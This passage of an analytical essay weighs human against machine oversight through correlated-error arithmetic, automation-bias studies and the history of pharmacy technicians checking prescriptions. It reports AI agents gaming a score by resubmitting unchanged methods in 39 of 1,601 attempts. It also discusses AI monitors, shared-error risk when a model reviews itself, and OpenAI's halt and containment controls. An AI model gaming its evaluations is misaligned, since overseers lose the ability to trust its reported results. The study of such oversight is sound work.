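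For now people seem to be better than machines at this step, but the evidence is thin and comes from research planning, which only partly resembles deciding whether a loan system is safe to use. The 53% figure should worry anyone hoping to build a profession on human judgment. In Abbott's account, professions keep their hold on inference because outsiders believe that trained people reason better about hard cases. If two trained overseers disagree about half the time, a client might reasonably ask what the training adds. Overall agreement was 49% after researchers discussed their judgments, and it rose only for judgments they felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. Overseers might therefore do better to discuss hard cases and give a verdict only when they feel sure, which would leave some clients without an answer.

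### Repairing a fault that has a score

Machines are much better at treating faults than at judging proposals, if someone has already picked the fault and found a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such faults to treat in small open models, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests.

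Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see. The agents kept going for up to 48 hours.

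Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% honest answers to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. A method that did well on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third scored zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on only one benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

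The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

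The contest favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers got one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The imbalance may matter less to an employer, because agents can repeat attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

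Chen and colleagues also found that agents did about equally well whether they started from a human idea (30 runs) or chose their own direction (another 30). This gives little support to a senior overseer who hopes to keep control by setting the direction and leaving the experiments to machines, at least for problems that already have good benchmarks.

People chose the ten faults and the benchmarks. That choice mattered because when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects people to keep this part of the work, because someone must decide which numbers are worth raising and some questions are hard to turn into numbers. One such question is whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. The agents also never had to decide whether to retrain a model, withdraw it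 or accept the fault. The lender would still face that decision if its system turned out to be unfair in one district.

After the runs, an automated monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts by the agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Together they confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these 39 attempts. Few people would want to read 1,601 such records, so machines will probably keep this job. But the reviewer was the same model as the agents, which raises the risk of a shared error, a mistake that both miss because they fail on the same cases.

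### Testing the barriers and stopping the system

An overseer's strongest remedy is to stop the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also trains its most advanced models behind barriers that cut them off from the live internet, and its strongest models continually test those barriers. Human red-teamers used to be the obvious choice for this testing, but they can't do it around the clock.

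Rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 changed who has to act when something looks wrong. Under them, automated investigators follow a model's reasoning and tool use, and raise an alert when they see a possible violation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the process stops at once if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

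Here a person has to act to keep the training run going, whereas in most workplaces a human overseer has to act to stop a machine. This protects against overseers who are slow, distracted or afraid to interrupt an expensive project. The staff can still overrule the auditing AI, but they have half an hour to work out what it found, and the cost of a stopped training run gives them a reason to decide it found nothing.

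## Does a human check add anything to a machine check?

A human check adds something to a machine check when the person catches errors that the machine misses. People and language models learn in very different ways, so they seem likely to miss different errors, and much of the case for keeping human overseers depends on this. But people who see the machine's verdict first can catch far fewer of the errors it missed, and people who read only a small sample catch hardly any.

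### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the lender's system makes 10,000 loan decisions in a quarter, and 50 of them are bad. A machine checker reads them all and misses a fifth of the bad ones, so 10 get through. The lender then adds a second reader, a person or machine that independently examines the same decisions. The lender holds a decision back if either reader objects, so a bad decision gets through only if both miss it.

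How many get through depends on how far the two readers miss the same ones. If each misses a fraction m of the bad decisions, and their misses have correlation r, then:

fraction both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

Two readers whose errors are unrelated would both miss a share m² of the decisions by chance, and the rest of the formula is the extra share they both miss because their errors are correlated. If each reader is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each reader's scores have a variance of m(1 − m). By the definition of correlation, the share both miss exceeds m² by r times that variance. If r is 1, the formula comes to m, because the readers miss exactly the same decisions, and the lender gains nothing by paying for the second reader.

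With m at 0.2, two independent machines both miss 0.04 of the bad decisions, or 2 of the 50 on average. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 6.8 of the 50. Suppose a person replaces the second machine and misses 40% of bad decisions, twice as many as the machine. If the person's misses are unrelated to the remaining machine's, they both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 4 of the 50.

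A second machine does as well as this person when 0.04 + 0.16r = 0.08, which gives a break-even correlation of 0.25. If the machines' misses are more closely correlated than that, the person is the better addition, despite missing more errors alone. If each machine misses a fraction m of errors and the person misses a fraction h, the break-even is (h − m) ÷ (1 − m). For the same person, it rises to 0.33 if each machine misses only a tenth, so better machines can share more of their misses and still match the person.

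The formula leaves out two things that matter to anyone paying for the check, and the first is false alarms. Someone who rejected 60% of all decisions at random would also miss 40% of the bad ones, independently of any machine. That person would score as well as the reader in the example but would also reject 5,970 good decisions, so an independent reader is useful only if they can tell good decisions from bad ones.

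The other is coverage, because the person in the example reads all 10,000 decisions, while the lender's auditors check a few hundred. If they read 300 chosen at random, they would on average see 0.3 of the machine's ten misses and catch 0.18, leaving 9.8 bad decisions undetected. To do as well as the second machine with a correlation of 0.6, they would have to read more than half of the 10,000. For high-volume work, a mediocre second machine that reads every decision therefore catches more errors than an independent person who can't read them all.

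### How often machines make the same mistakes

Two models can agree a lot without sharing errors. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore built a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

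similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how much probability each model gave to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. For instance, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger model from Meta 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. A judge from another company may still have this bias if the two models are alike. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became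 more similar as the models became more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider tended to share errors, but larger and more accurate models shared many even across providers.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm this with newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

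Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With the measured correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

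Human panels did about twice as well by this measure, with ten annotators providing four to six effective votes. This supports the case for human checks, but the comparison favoured people because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. If all nine models shared a reading that most people didn't, it would count as nine errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well more recent models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two readers gives nearly the same figure, about 7.4 times, for an error rate of 8% and the models' correlation of 0.56.

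| Judges | Correlation between their errors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six leading models, three of them from Google | 0.44 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt | 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues |
| A leading model paired with a small open one | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

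The correlation between leading models' errors is well above the break-even of 0.25, so in the lender's example the independent person would beat a second leading model. The last row is more worrying for human overseers, because the small open models were wrong on about a third of the pairs but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the leading models. For readers with different miss rates a and b, the formula becomes ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). If the lender added a model that misses 34% to its existing checker, with a correlation of 0.07, 4.1 of the 50 bad decisions would get through, almost exactly the same as with the person. The small model would also read all 10,000 decisions for very little money.

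It would also raise many false alarms, and choosing between two answers is not the same as spotting a bad loan decision. Still, if the lender wants independence, an old or weak model may provide some.

### Does a different model help?

One possible remedy for shared errors is to use a different model for the second check. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on a task similar to an audit. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of work (software, tutorials and presentation scripts), with five planted errors in each. One review by the same model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the 150 errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model.

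The gain may have come as much from better reviewing as from independence. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, and a lightweight outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song also excluded one set of baseline reviews after finding most of their wording in the script that had saved them. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, leaving many for a person to find.

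Changing the type of machine may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper, faster automated judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and using each company's more expensive models didn't change that. The study didn't establish whether the cause was shared training, ambiguous marking rules or disagreement among the people who had supplied the right answers. If ambiguous rules caused the shared errors, a person who marks strictly by those rules might make them too.

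### Is the person independent?

People who work without seeing a machine's answer seem to make different mistakes from the machine. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 people without forensic training and four AI models tried to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. The four models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they caught on average only 5.9% of the fakes from the most convincing image generator, while people caught 48.5%.

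A second human reader looks less useful here once false alarms are counted. People also called 35.8% of the real photographs fake, so on those hard images they did little better than guessing. Their errors were independent of the machines' partly because many were close to random. Trained examiners might do much better, but Tan and colleagues didn't test any.

Most human overseers see the machine's answer before they give their own, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less carefully for its mistakes. A study published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026 measured how much this bias worsens the performance of experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme.

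*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, each examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had filled the set with hard cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark and 14 healthy patients in whom it had marked something. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

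Without AI, the readers caught a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, so they had the skill to find most of them. With the AI, which marked nothing in these cases, they caught a median of 39%. They also looked around the images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

Wrong marks did much less harm. Among healthy patients in whom the AI had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Readers seem to have been fairly good at dismissing false alarms when they could see what had triggered them. When the AI missed a cancer, they had no mark to evaluate, and a human auditor is in the same position when an AI checker reports no problems.

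Both sensitivity figures apply directly to the lender's example because they measure how well people do on cases the machine has already missed. The machine lets 10 bad decisions through. Readers who had not seen its verdict would catch 71% of these and miss 2.9. Readers who had seen it would catch only 39% and miss 6.1, so seeing the verdict first reduces the number of bad decisions they catch by nearly half.

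A second machine that misses a fifth of bad decisions would need a correlation of about 0.11 with the first to match the unassisted readers, which is very hard to achieve between leading models. It could match the assisted readers with a correlation of 0.51, and the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were around that level. On these figures, a person who sees the machine's answer first adds about as much as another leading model and costs a lot more.

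The study was small, and its researchers call it a pilot, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers always used the AI in the second round, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of reading the cases again. It tested one company's tool, and Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience working with AI. Two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in real screening, so the useful result is the difference between the two figures, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often readers miss cancers in a clinic.

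Other experiments found a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

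Showing people why a machine reached its answer only partly protects them from being misled by it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study that gave image readers heatmaps of the areas behind the AI's answer. The readers still made biased decisions in about one in five cases where the researchers had manipulated the AI's output.

AI can still make radiologists better overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an experiment with 150 mammograms, found that readers were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue with AI support. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes another study, from July 2026, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in finding cancers. A tool can help with so many ordinary cases that patients benefit on balance,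 even though readers catch fewer of its misses. A hospital may reasonably accept that trade, but it isn't acceptable for an overseer whose whole job is to catch those misses.

### Teams that do worse than the machine

In the lender's example, either the machine or the person can stop a decision, so adding a person can't let more bad decisions through. In many workplaces, though, the machine advises and the person decides, so the person can dismiss a correct warning. The lender's machine correctly flags 40 of the 50 bad decisions. If the lender's auditors dismiss a tenth of those flags, 4 more bad decisions get through. Both miss another 6.1 when the auditors see the machine's verdict first, so 10.1 get through in total, slightly more than the 10 the machine would have let through alone.

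In experiments, human-AI teams often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, measuring differences in standard deviations so that they could combine studies with different scoring. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI by 0.35. Their 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found the same pattern with a smaller loss of 0.23.

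The loss depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the 2024 results separately for each case. When the person was better, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the same analysis. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but an employer would still have done better using only the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

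As machines improve, pairing them with human overseers goes from helpful to harmful. Better machines may also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Results varied widely around the averages, and the tasks included creative work as well as decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues also left nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction to AI agents. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from a different model family check more. They acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors, so their evidence about human oversight depends on the kind of machine check that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues question.

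They also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests a better arrangement. The comparison was exploratory and doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. An auditor who telephones a refused applicant, or asks a branch why its applications look odd, has information that the checker never had. That seems to make the auditor's judgment more independent than a second opinion on the same file would be.

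### Reading blind, sampling and planting errors

The simplest defence against automation bias is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Pesapane advises trainee radiologists to do this, and calls it the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. Software could enforce it by hiding the AI's verdict until the reader has recorded their own. In the example, that would reduce the number of bad decisions that get through from 6.1 to 2.9. It might also slow the loss of skill among people who rarely read a case unaided.

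Blind reading gives up the time people could save by using the machine's answer, and saving time is usually why the employer bought the machine. It also suits some kinds of oversight better than others. An auditor can decide a loan application from the file and then compare the result with the system's decision. Someone checking 10,000 lines of AI-written code can avoid seeing the machine checker's report, but to be fully blind they would have to write the program again without seeing the code. If they do read the code, it may look convincing enough to mislead them.

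Using blind readers costs less if they check only a random sample of the decisions the machine has passed. They judge these without seeing its verdict, which gives an estimate of how often the machine is wrong. In an editorial on the July study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that hospitals do something similar by regularly testing the AI on a separate set of cases that represents their own patients. These tests could reveal a decline in the AI's performance after a software update, which readers who had come to trust the tool might overlook.

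People can estimate the number of errors by reading a sample of decisions, but the sample must be large, and they won't find most of the errors. If perfect readers found nothing wrong in 300 decisions that the lender's checker had passed, the lender could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed decisions were bad. In 10,000 decisions, that limit allows for nearly 100 bad ones, although the true number is 10. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the readers would have to read about 3,000 decisions and again find nothing wrong. Readers who miss 40% of bad decisions would have to read even more.

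Many organisations prefer to have people review the cases on which two machines disagree. This is a sensible way to settle disputes, but it can't find errors that both machines make, because they agree on those cases. To find these errors, people also have to review a sample of the decisions that every machine passed.

One way to test reviewers is to slip faulty cases into their normal work and record who catches them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts this way, for example by changing an abstract to report a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results gave 2.25. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, planted errors in the advice instead. They gave six radiologists sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays and made 12 of those results wrong.

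The lender could plant errors to measure the correlation between the machine's misses and the auditors' misses, which the rest of the analysis depends on. Suppose it plants 100 bad decisions, and the machine misses 20 and the auditors miss 40. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 8 of the same decisions. If both miss 14, the correlation is about 0.3. At that correlation, the auditors in the example would be no better than a second machine with a correlation of 0.6, even if they read everything.

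Planting errors may also keep readers alert. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer, and says that about 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have breast cancer. The lender's bad decisions start at a similar rate of 0.5%. Once the machine has removed 40 of them, about 0.1% of the remaining decisions are bad. As the machine improves, its misses become rarer and people find it harder to keep looking properly. Planted errors make faults more common again, though readers may learn to recognise them, and nobody can plant a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

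### Detection, accountability or neither

A human check improves detection when the person can tell good from bad in cases the machine gets wrong, and reads enough of those cases before seeing the machine's answer. This is most realistic when decisions are few and important, such as whether to release a model or what caused a serious incident. It can also work for part of a larger job. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second human reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms caused by large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those caused by harmless masses. A manager with figures like these could send people only the cases where they help.

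If the lender dismisses five auditors and keeps one to sign the machine's reports, that auditor adds accountability but catches almost no further errors, so the same 10 bad decisions get through. The auditor still has some value as someone who can explain the process to a regulator, take complaints and be disciplined for negligence, provided that they understand what they sign and can refuse to sign it. They may also be useful in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues count taking over when a system fails, or reaches the limit of its competence, as a form of effective oversight separate from finding errors. But the lender should not record the signature as a second check or use it to justify spending less on the first.

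A lender's employee who must approve hundreds of machine verdicts an hour, sees each verdict before judging the case, and has no practical way to reject one will catch few errors. The employee can't honestly answer for the errors that remain, but may well be blamed for them. The lender would be safer if it dropped this step and admitted that nobody was checking, because managers who believe a person is checking have less reason to pay for a check that works.

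## What happened to pharmacists when others could check prescriptions?

Pharmacists have given up making medicines and picking them off the shelf, and they are now giving up the final check that the right medicine is in the bag. They still decide whether a medicine suits the patient, and they have added clinical work such as vaccination and prescribing. Technicians took over much of the checking, often of other technicians' work, which makes pharmacy the closest precedent for AI auditing AI. The precedent is mostly encouraging for AI overseers, though money for the new role has been slow to come.

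### From making medicines to advising on them

British rules on who must supervise a pharmacy go back to a 1933 Act. Pharmacists then still routinely made medicines by hand (compounding), as peers recalled in the House of Lords debate *Human Medicines (Authorisation by Pharmacists and Supervision by Pharmacy Technicians) Order 2025* (Hansard, 2025). Most medicines now arrive ready packed from manufacturers, which has left pharmacists handing them over on a doctor's instructions.

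In 1968 the sociologists Norman Denzin and Curtis Mettlin described pharmacy as a case of incomplete professionalisation, in an article later reprinted as Denzin's *Incomplete professionalization* (2008). Pharmacists had the schools, licences and associations of a profession, but they had never gained control over the drug itself, and many were also shopkeepers. A lecture to American pharmacists, Harvey Whitney Lecture Award's *1976 Award Recipient* (1976), lists names that other social scientists gave pharmacy, including "marginal profession" and "quasiprofession".

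Pharmacists had claimed an object, the drug, which in Abbott's account is a weaker kind of claim than claiming an activity. They responded by claiming an activity, advising on how drugs work in particular patients. This has worked well in Britain, where most newly qualified pharmacists now start work as independent prescribers, according to the Royal College of Pharmacy (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) announced in *Pharmacy shake-up to save patients repeat trips for medicines* that pharmacists will also be able to supply a different strength or form of a medicine when stocks are short.

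### The robot and the people who loaded it

Hospital pharmacists often welcomed machines because they wanted to spend less time in the dispensary. *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (Barrett et al., 2011) followed the arrival of dispensing robots at two British hospital pharmacies through 20 days of observation and 41 interviews. Each pharmacy filled 300 to 350 prescriptions a day.

A pharmacist first screened the prescription. Then someone, usually a technician, typed the label and picked the medicine from the shelves. A pharmacist or an accredited technician made the final check, but technicians could not check medicines they had picked themselves. A robot took over most of the picking.

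Pharmacists gained time for research and for patients on the wards. Technicians learned to repair and reprogram the robot, and felt their work had become more professional. The two groups had planned the installation together and didn't fight over the boundary between their jobs, because each got something it wanted.

The assistants, who had no formal training and kept the shelves stocked, fared badly. Nobody had included them in the planning. The robot's software put patients' orders first, ward orders second and restocking last, so assistants had to wait to load boxes that they used to put straight on a shelf. When large ward orders held up the front desk, a pharmacist and the chief technician capped requests at nine of any item, and assistants had to pick bigger orders by hand. They also had no password for clearing jams, and one assistant had to fetch a technician at least five times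 in one day for a repair that took seconds.

The robot then began to issue the wrong medicine occasionally. The cause seemed to be digital, but pharmacists and technicians reasoned that the robot couldn't be wrong, so they closely watched the assistants load it. The error was still there when the fieldwork ended.

Barrett and colleagues think the outcome might have been quite different if assistants had joined the planning and learned to use the software. Two pharmacies under one chief pharmacist are a small sample, but AI oversight has a similar division of labour. Auditors who choose and configure a machine checker are like the technicians. Raters who supply it with examples are closer to the assistants, and may find their work more fragmented and more closely watched.

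Beard (2016), in *Electronic Prescribing and Robotic Dispensing*, cites a study in which dispensing errors fell from 637 to 338 per 100,000 items with a robot, while output rose from 7.25 to 12 items an hour. Beard thinks errors could fall close to zero if the doctor's electronic prescription were used to print the label and select the barcode for the robot to fetch, because nobody could then mistype the label or pick the wrong box. The errors at the two hospitals are a reason to doubt this. A more basic problem is that the design doesn't check whether the prescription is right. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose, the system will supply that dose with a perfect label, so somebody still has to question the prescription.

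### Technicians checking technicians

In most American states, the law required a pharmacist to verify every finished prescription. Under tech-check-tech, one technician fills the prescription and a second, specially trained technician confirms the drug, dose, form and quantity. The pharmacist still judges whether the medicine is appropriate and advises the patient. The second technician has much the same background as the first and costs less than a pharmacist. Vendors offer roughly the same thing when they use one AI model to check another, because the checker is similar to the model it checks and costs less than a human expert.

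Hospitals were the first to try letting people other than pharmacists check prescriptions. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) compared how accurately the two groups checked trays of single doses for inpatients. Pharmacists were 99.52% accurate and certified technicians 99.89%, a statistically significant difference.

*Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* (Andreski, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2017 pilot in Wisconsin in which 13 community pharmacies submitted data. The pharmacies first measured their pharmacists' error rate by having a second person recheck at least 50 pharmacist-verified prescriptions a day for 15 days. Technicians then took over verification, and a pharmacist rechecked at least 5% of each technician's work every day. The audits found errors in 0.16% of the 12,891 prescriptions that pharmacists had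 verified (roughly 21 errors) and 0.01% of the 27,447 that technicians had verified (roughly three).

Andreski and colleagues also summarise two earlier trials, one at seven community pharmacies in Iowa and one at the University of Wisconsin's health system.

| Setting | Errors after a pharmacist's check | Errors after a technician's check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trays of single doses | 0.48% | 0.11% | Ambrose and colleagues |
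| Seven Iowa community pharmacies | 0.27% | 0.51% | Andreski and colleagues |
| Wisconsin mail-order and outpatient pharmacies | 0.26% | 0.05% | Andreski and colleagues |
| Thirteen Wisconsin pharmacies | 0.16% | 0.01% | Andreski and colleagues |

The Iowa figures point the other way, although with so few pharmacies the difference could easily be due to chance. The 13-pharmacy pilot also favoured the technicians. Its organisers picked pharmacies with an exemplary record, and each pharmacy reported its own errors. Technicians couldn't verify prescriptions that staff had compounded, mailed or delivered, or any that had needed a software override, so they may have had easier work. The state's pharmacy society and the National Association of Chain Drug Stores funded the pilot. The association has an interest in the answer because its members employ both pharmacists and technicians, and it has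 used the Iowa results to argue that pharmacists should hand over the task.

High accuracy can also be weak evidence of careful checking when errors are rare. To qualify in Wisconsin, a technician had to verify 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8% accuracy. If the person filling them got two in a thousand wrong, a technician who approved everything without looking would pass. A 1991 hospital study that Andreski and colleagues cite dealt with this problem by planting errors, and its technicians were at least 99.94% accurate.

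The studies are good evidence that trained technicians can do this job safely, but weak evidence that they do it better than pharmacists. They also offer some reassurance about errors that two technicians share, because the error rates count a wrong drug or dose only if the first technician supplied it and the second missed it. The rates leave out any errors that the auditing pharmacist also missed.

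Part of the explanation is surely that the task has a clear right answer. The prescription names a drug and a quantity, and the contents of the bag either match or don't. Machine checkers also do best on tasks specified this clearly. The lender could adopt most of Wisconsin's safeguards by testing its checker on cases with known answers, keeping unusual applications away from it and having people recheck 5% of its work each day. It would need to repeat the test on known cases much more often than a pharmacy does, because a vendor can replace the model overnight.

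Having technicians check prescriptions freed pharmacists' time. In Iowa, the share of the day that pharmacists spent on dispensing fell from 67.3% to 48.6% over the pilot, according to the Iowa Department of Inspections, Appeals, and Licensing. In Wisconsin, only one pharmacy kept good enough records to compare, and the share of time its pharmacists spent on patient care rose from 26% to 59%. But Wisconsin had made each pharmacy declare that the pilot was for direct patient care and was not intended to reduce staffing, a promise that a lender buying a machine checker does not make to its auditors.

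### Britain's Order of December 2025

Britain is going further than Wisconsin, because its technicians will be able to run much of the dispensing process as well as check it. Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy supervision legislation to come into force in 2026* (2025) sets out two stages. Since 7 January 2026, pharmacists have been able to authorise staff to hand out checked and bagged prescriptions while the pharmacist is absent. From 10 December 2026, they can authorise a registered technician to prepare, dispense and sell medicines without a pharmacist's supervision, or to supervise others doing so. The legislation also provides for technicians to run the sterile units where hospitals prepare medicines for cancer patients and premature babies.

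The health minister Baroness Merron told the Lords that the old law was outdated and wasted pharmacists' skills. Patients were coming to collect medicines that were ready and leaving without them because the pharmacist was at lunch. The government wanted pharmacists to do more clinical work for the National Health Service and thought technicians were ready for the rest of the work, though using the new powers is optional.

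The government's consultation on letting pharmacy technicians supervise dispensing drew 5,054 replies, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pharmacy supervision* (2023). Baroness Hollins told the Lords that 76% of the pharmacists who replied opposed the idea, as did 58% of all respondents. Pharmacists' representative bodies mostly supported it. The Company Chemists' Association, which speaks for the large chains, backed it, and Community Pharmacy England says it broadly supports the change. The split isn't surprising, since employers can expect to save money.

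Hollins pointed out that technicians join the register with a qualification equivalent to two A-levels, while pharmacists have a master's degree. She also asked what would stop a chain from having one pharmacist at head office authorise technicians across all its shops. As she read the Order, only the pharmacist who gave an authorisation could withdraw it, so a colleague on the premises might be responsible for an arrangement they could not end. Merron replied that every community pharmacy must still have a pharmacist on the premises, and that professional guidance would deal with record-keeping and conflicting authorisations.

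The Pharmacists' Defence Association was not satisfied, and in April 2026 it said the regulator's draft standards could blur roles, weaken accountability and permit unsafe ways of working, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Proposed standards for responsible and superintendent pharmacists 'risk patient safety'* (2026). It wanted an explicit ban, supported by 95% of its members, on using authorisations for remote supervision. The regulator's final standards take effect on 10 December, the same day as the new powers, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) publishes new standards for responsible pharmacists* (2026).

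The regulator has raised the entry qualification for technicians by one level. Trainees must also prove they can do final accuracy checks before they register, according to Chemist+Druggist's *GPhC publishes new standards for pharmacy technicians*. These checks once required a pharmacist.

### What pharmacists kept

Pharmacists kept the clinical check and the power to authorise. They can attach conditions to an authorisation, such as excluding certain drugs or specifying when the technician must consult the pharmacist. In Abbott's terms this is subordination, and it suits the senior group as long as its members can refuse to authorise. A pharmacist whose employer has set a target for authorisations may find it hard to refuse.

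The clinical check has less legal protection than it seems to. Hollins could not find it in the Order, and Merron answered that professional guidance would set out when a pharmacist has to make one. Guidance is easier to change than legislation, so AI overseers who hope to keep the final judgment should probably want that role written into law.

Responsibility is another worry. Pharmacy Business reports that the pharmacist and the authorised technician will both be responsible for the tasks, and that another pharmacist can still step in if risks arise. Pharmacists will therefore answer for work they no longer see, but they will share that responsibility with someone a regulator can discipline. For this reason, the government held back the technicians' new powers in Northern Ireland until technicians become a registered profession there, which Merron expected by April 2027. An AI overseer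 who authorised a machine checker would have no registered colleague to share responsibility with.

The judgment that pharmacists kept seems to add something to a software check. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous medicines, where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. Under a new way of working built around the pharmacists, they identified 400 of 39,810 prescriptions (1%) as improper, compared with 94 of 39,798 in a control group. If the prescriptions were similar and the extra findings were real problems, the control group missed about three-quarters of the problems it could have found, so having a qualified person in the process was not enough.

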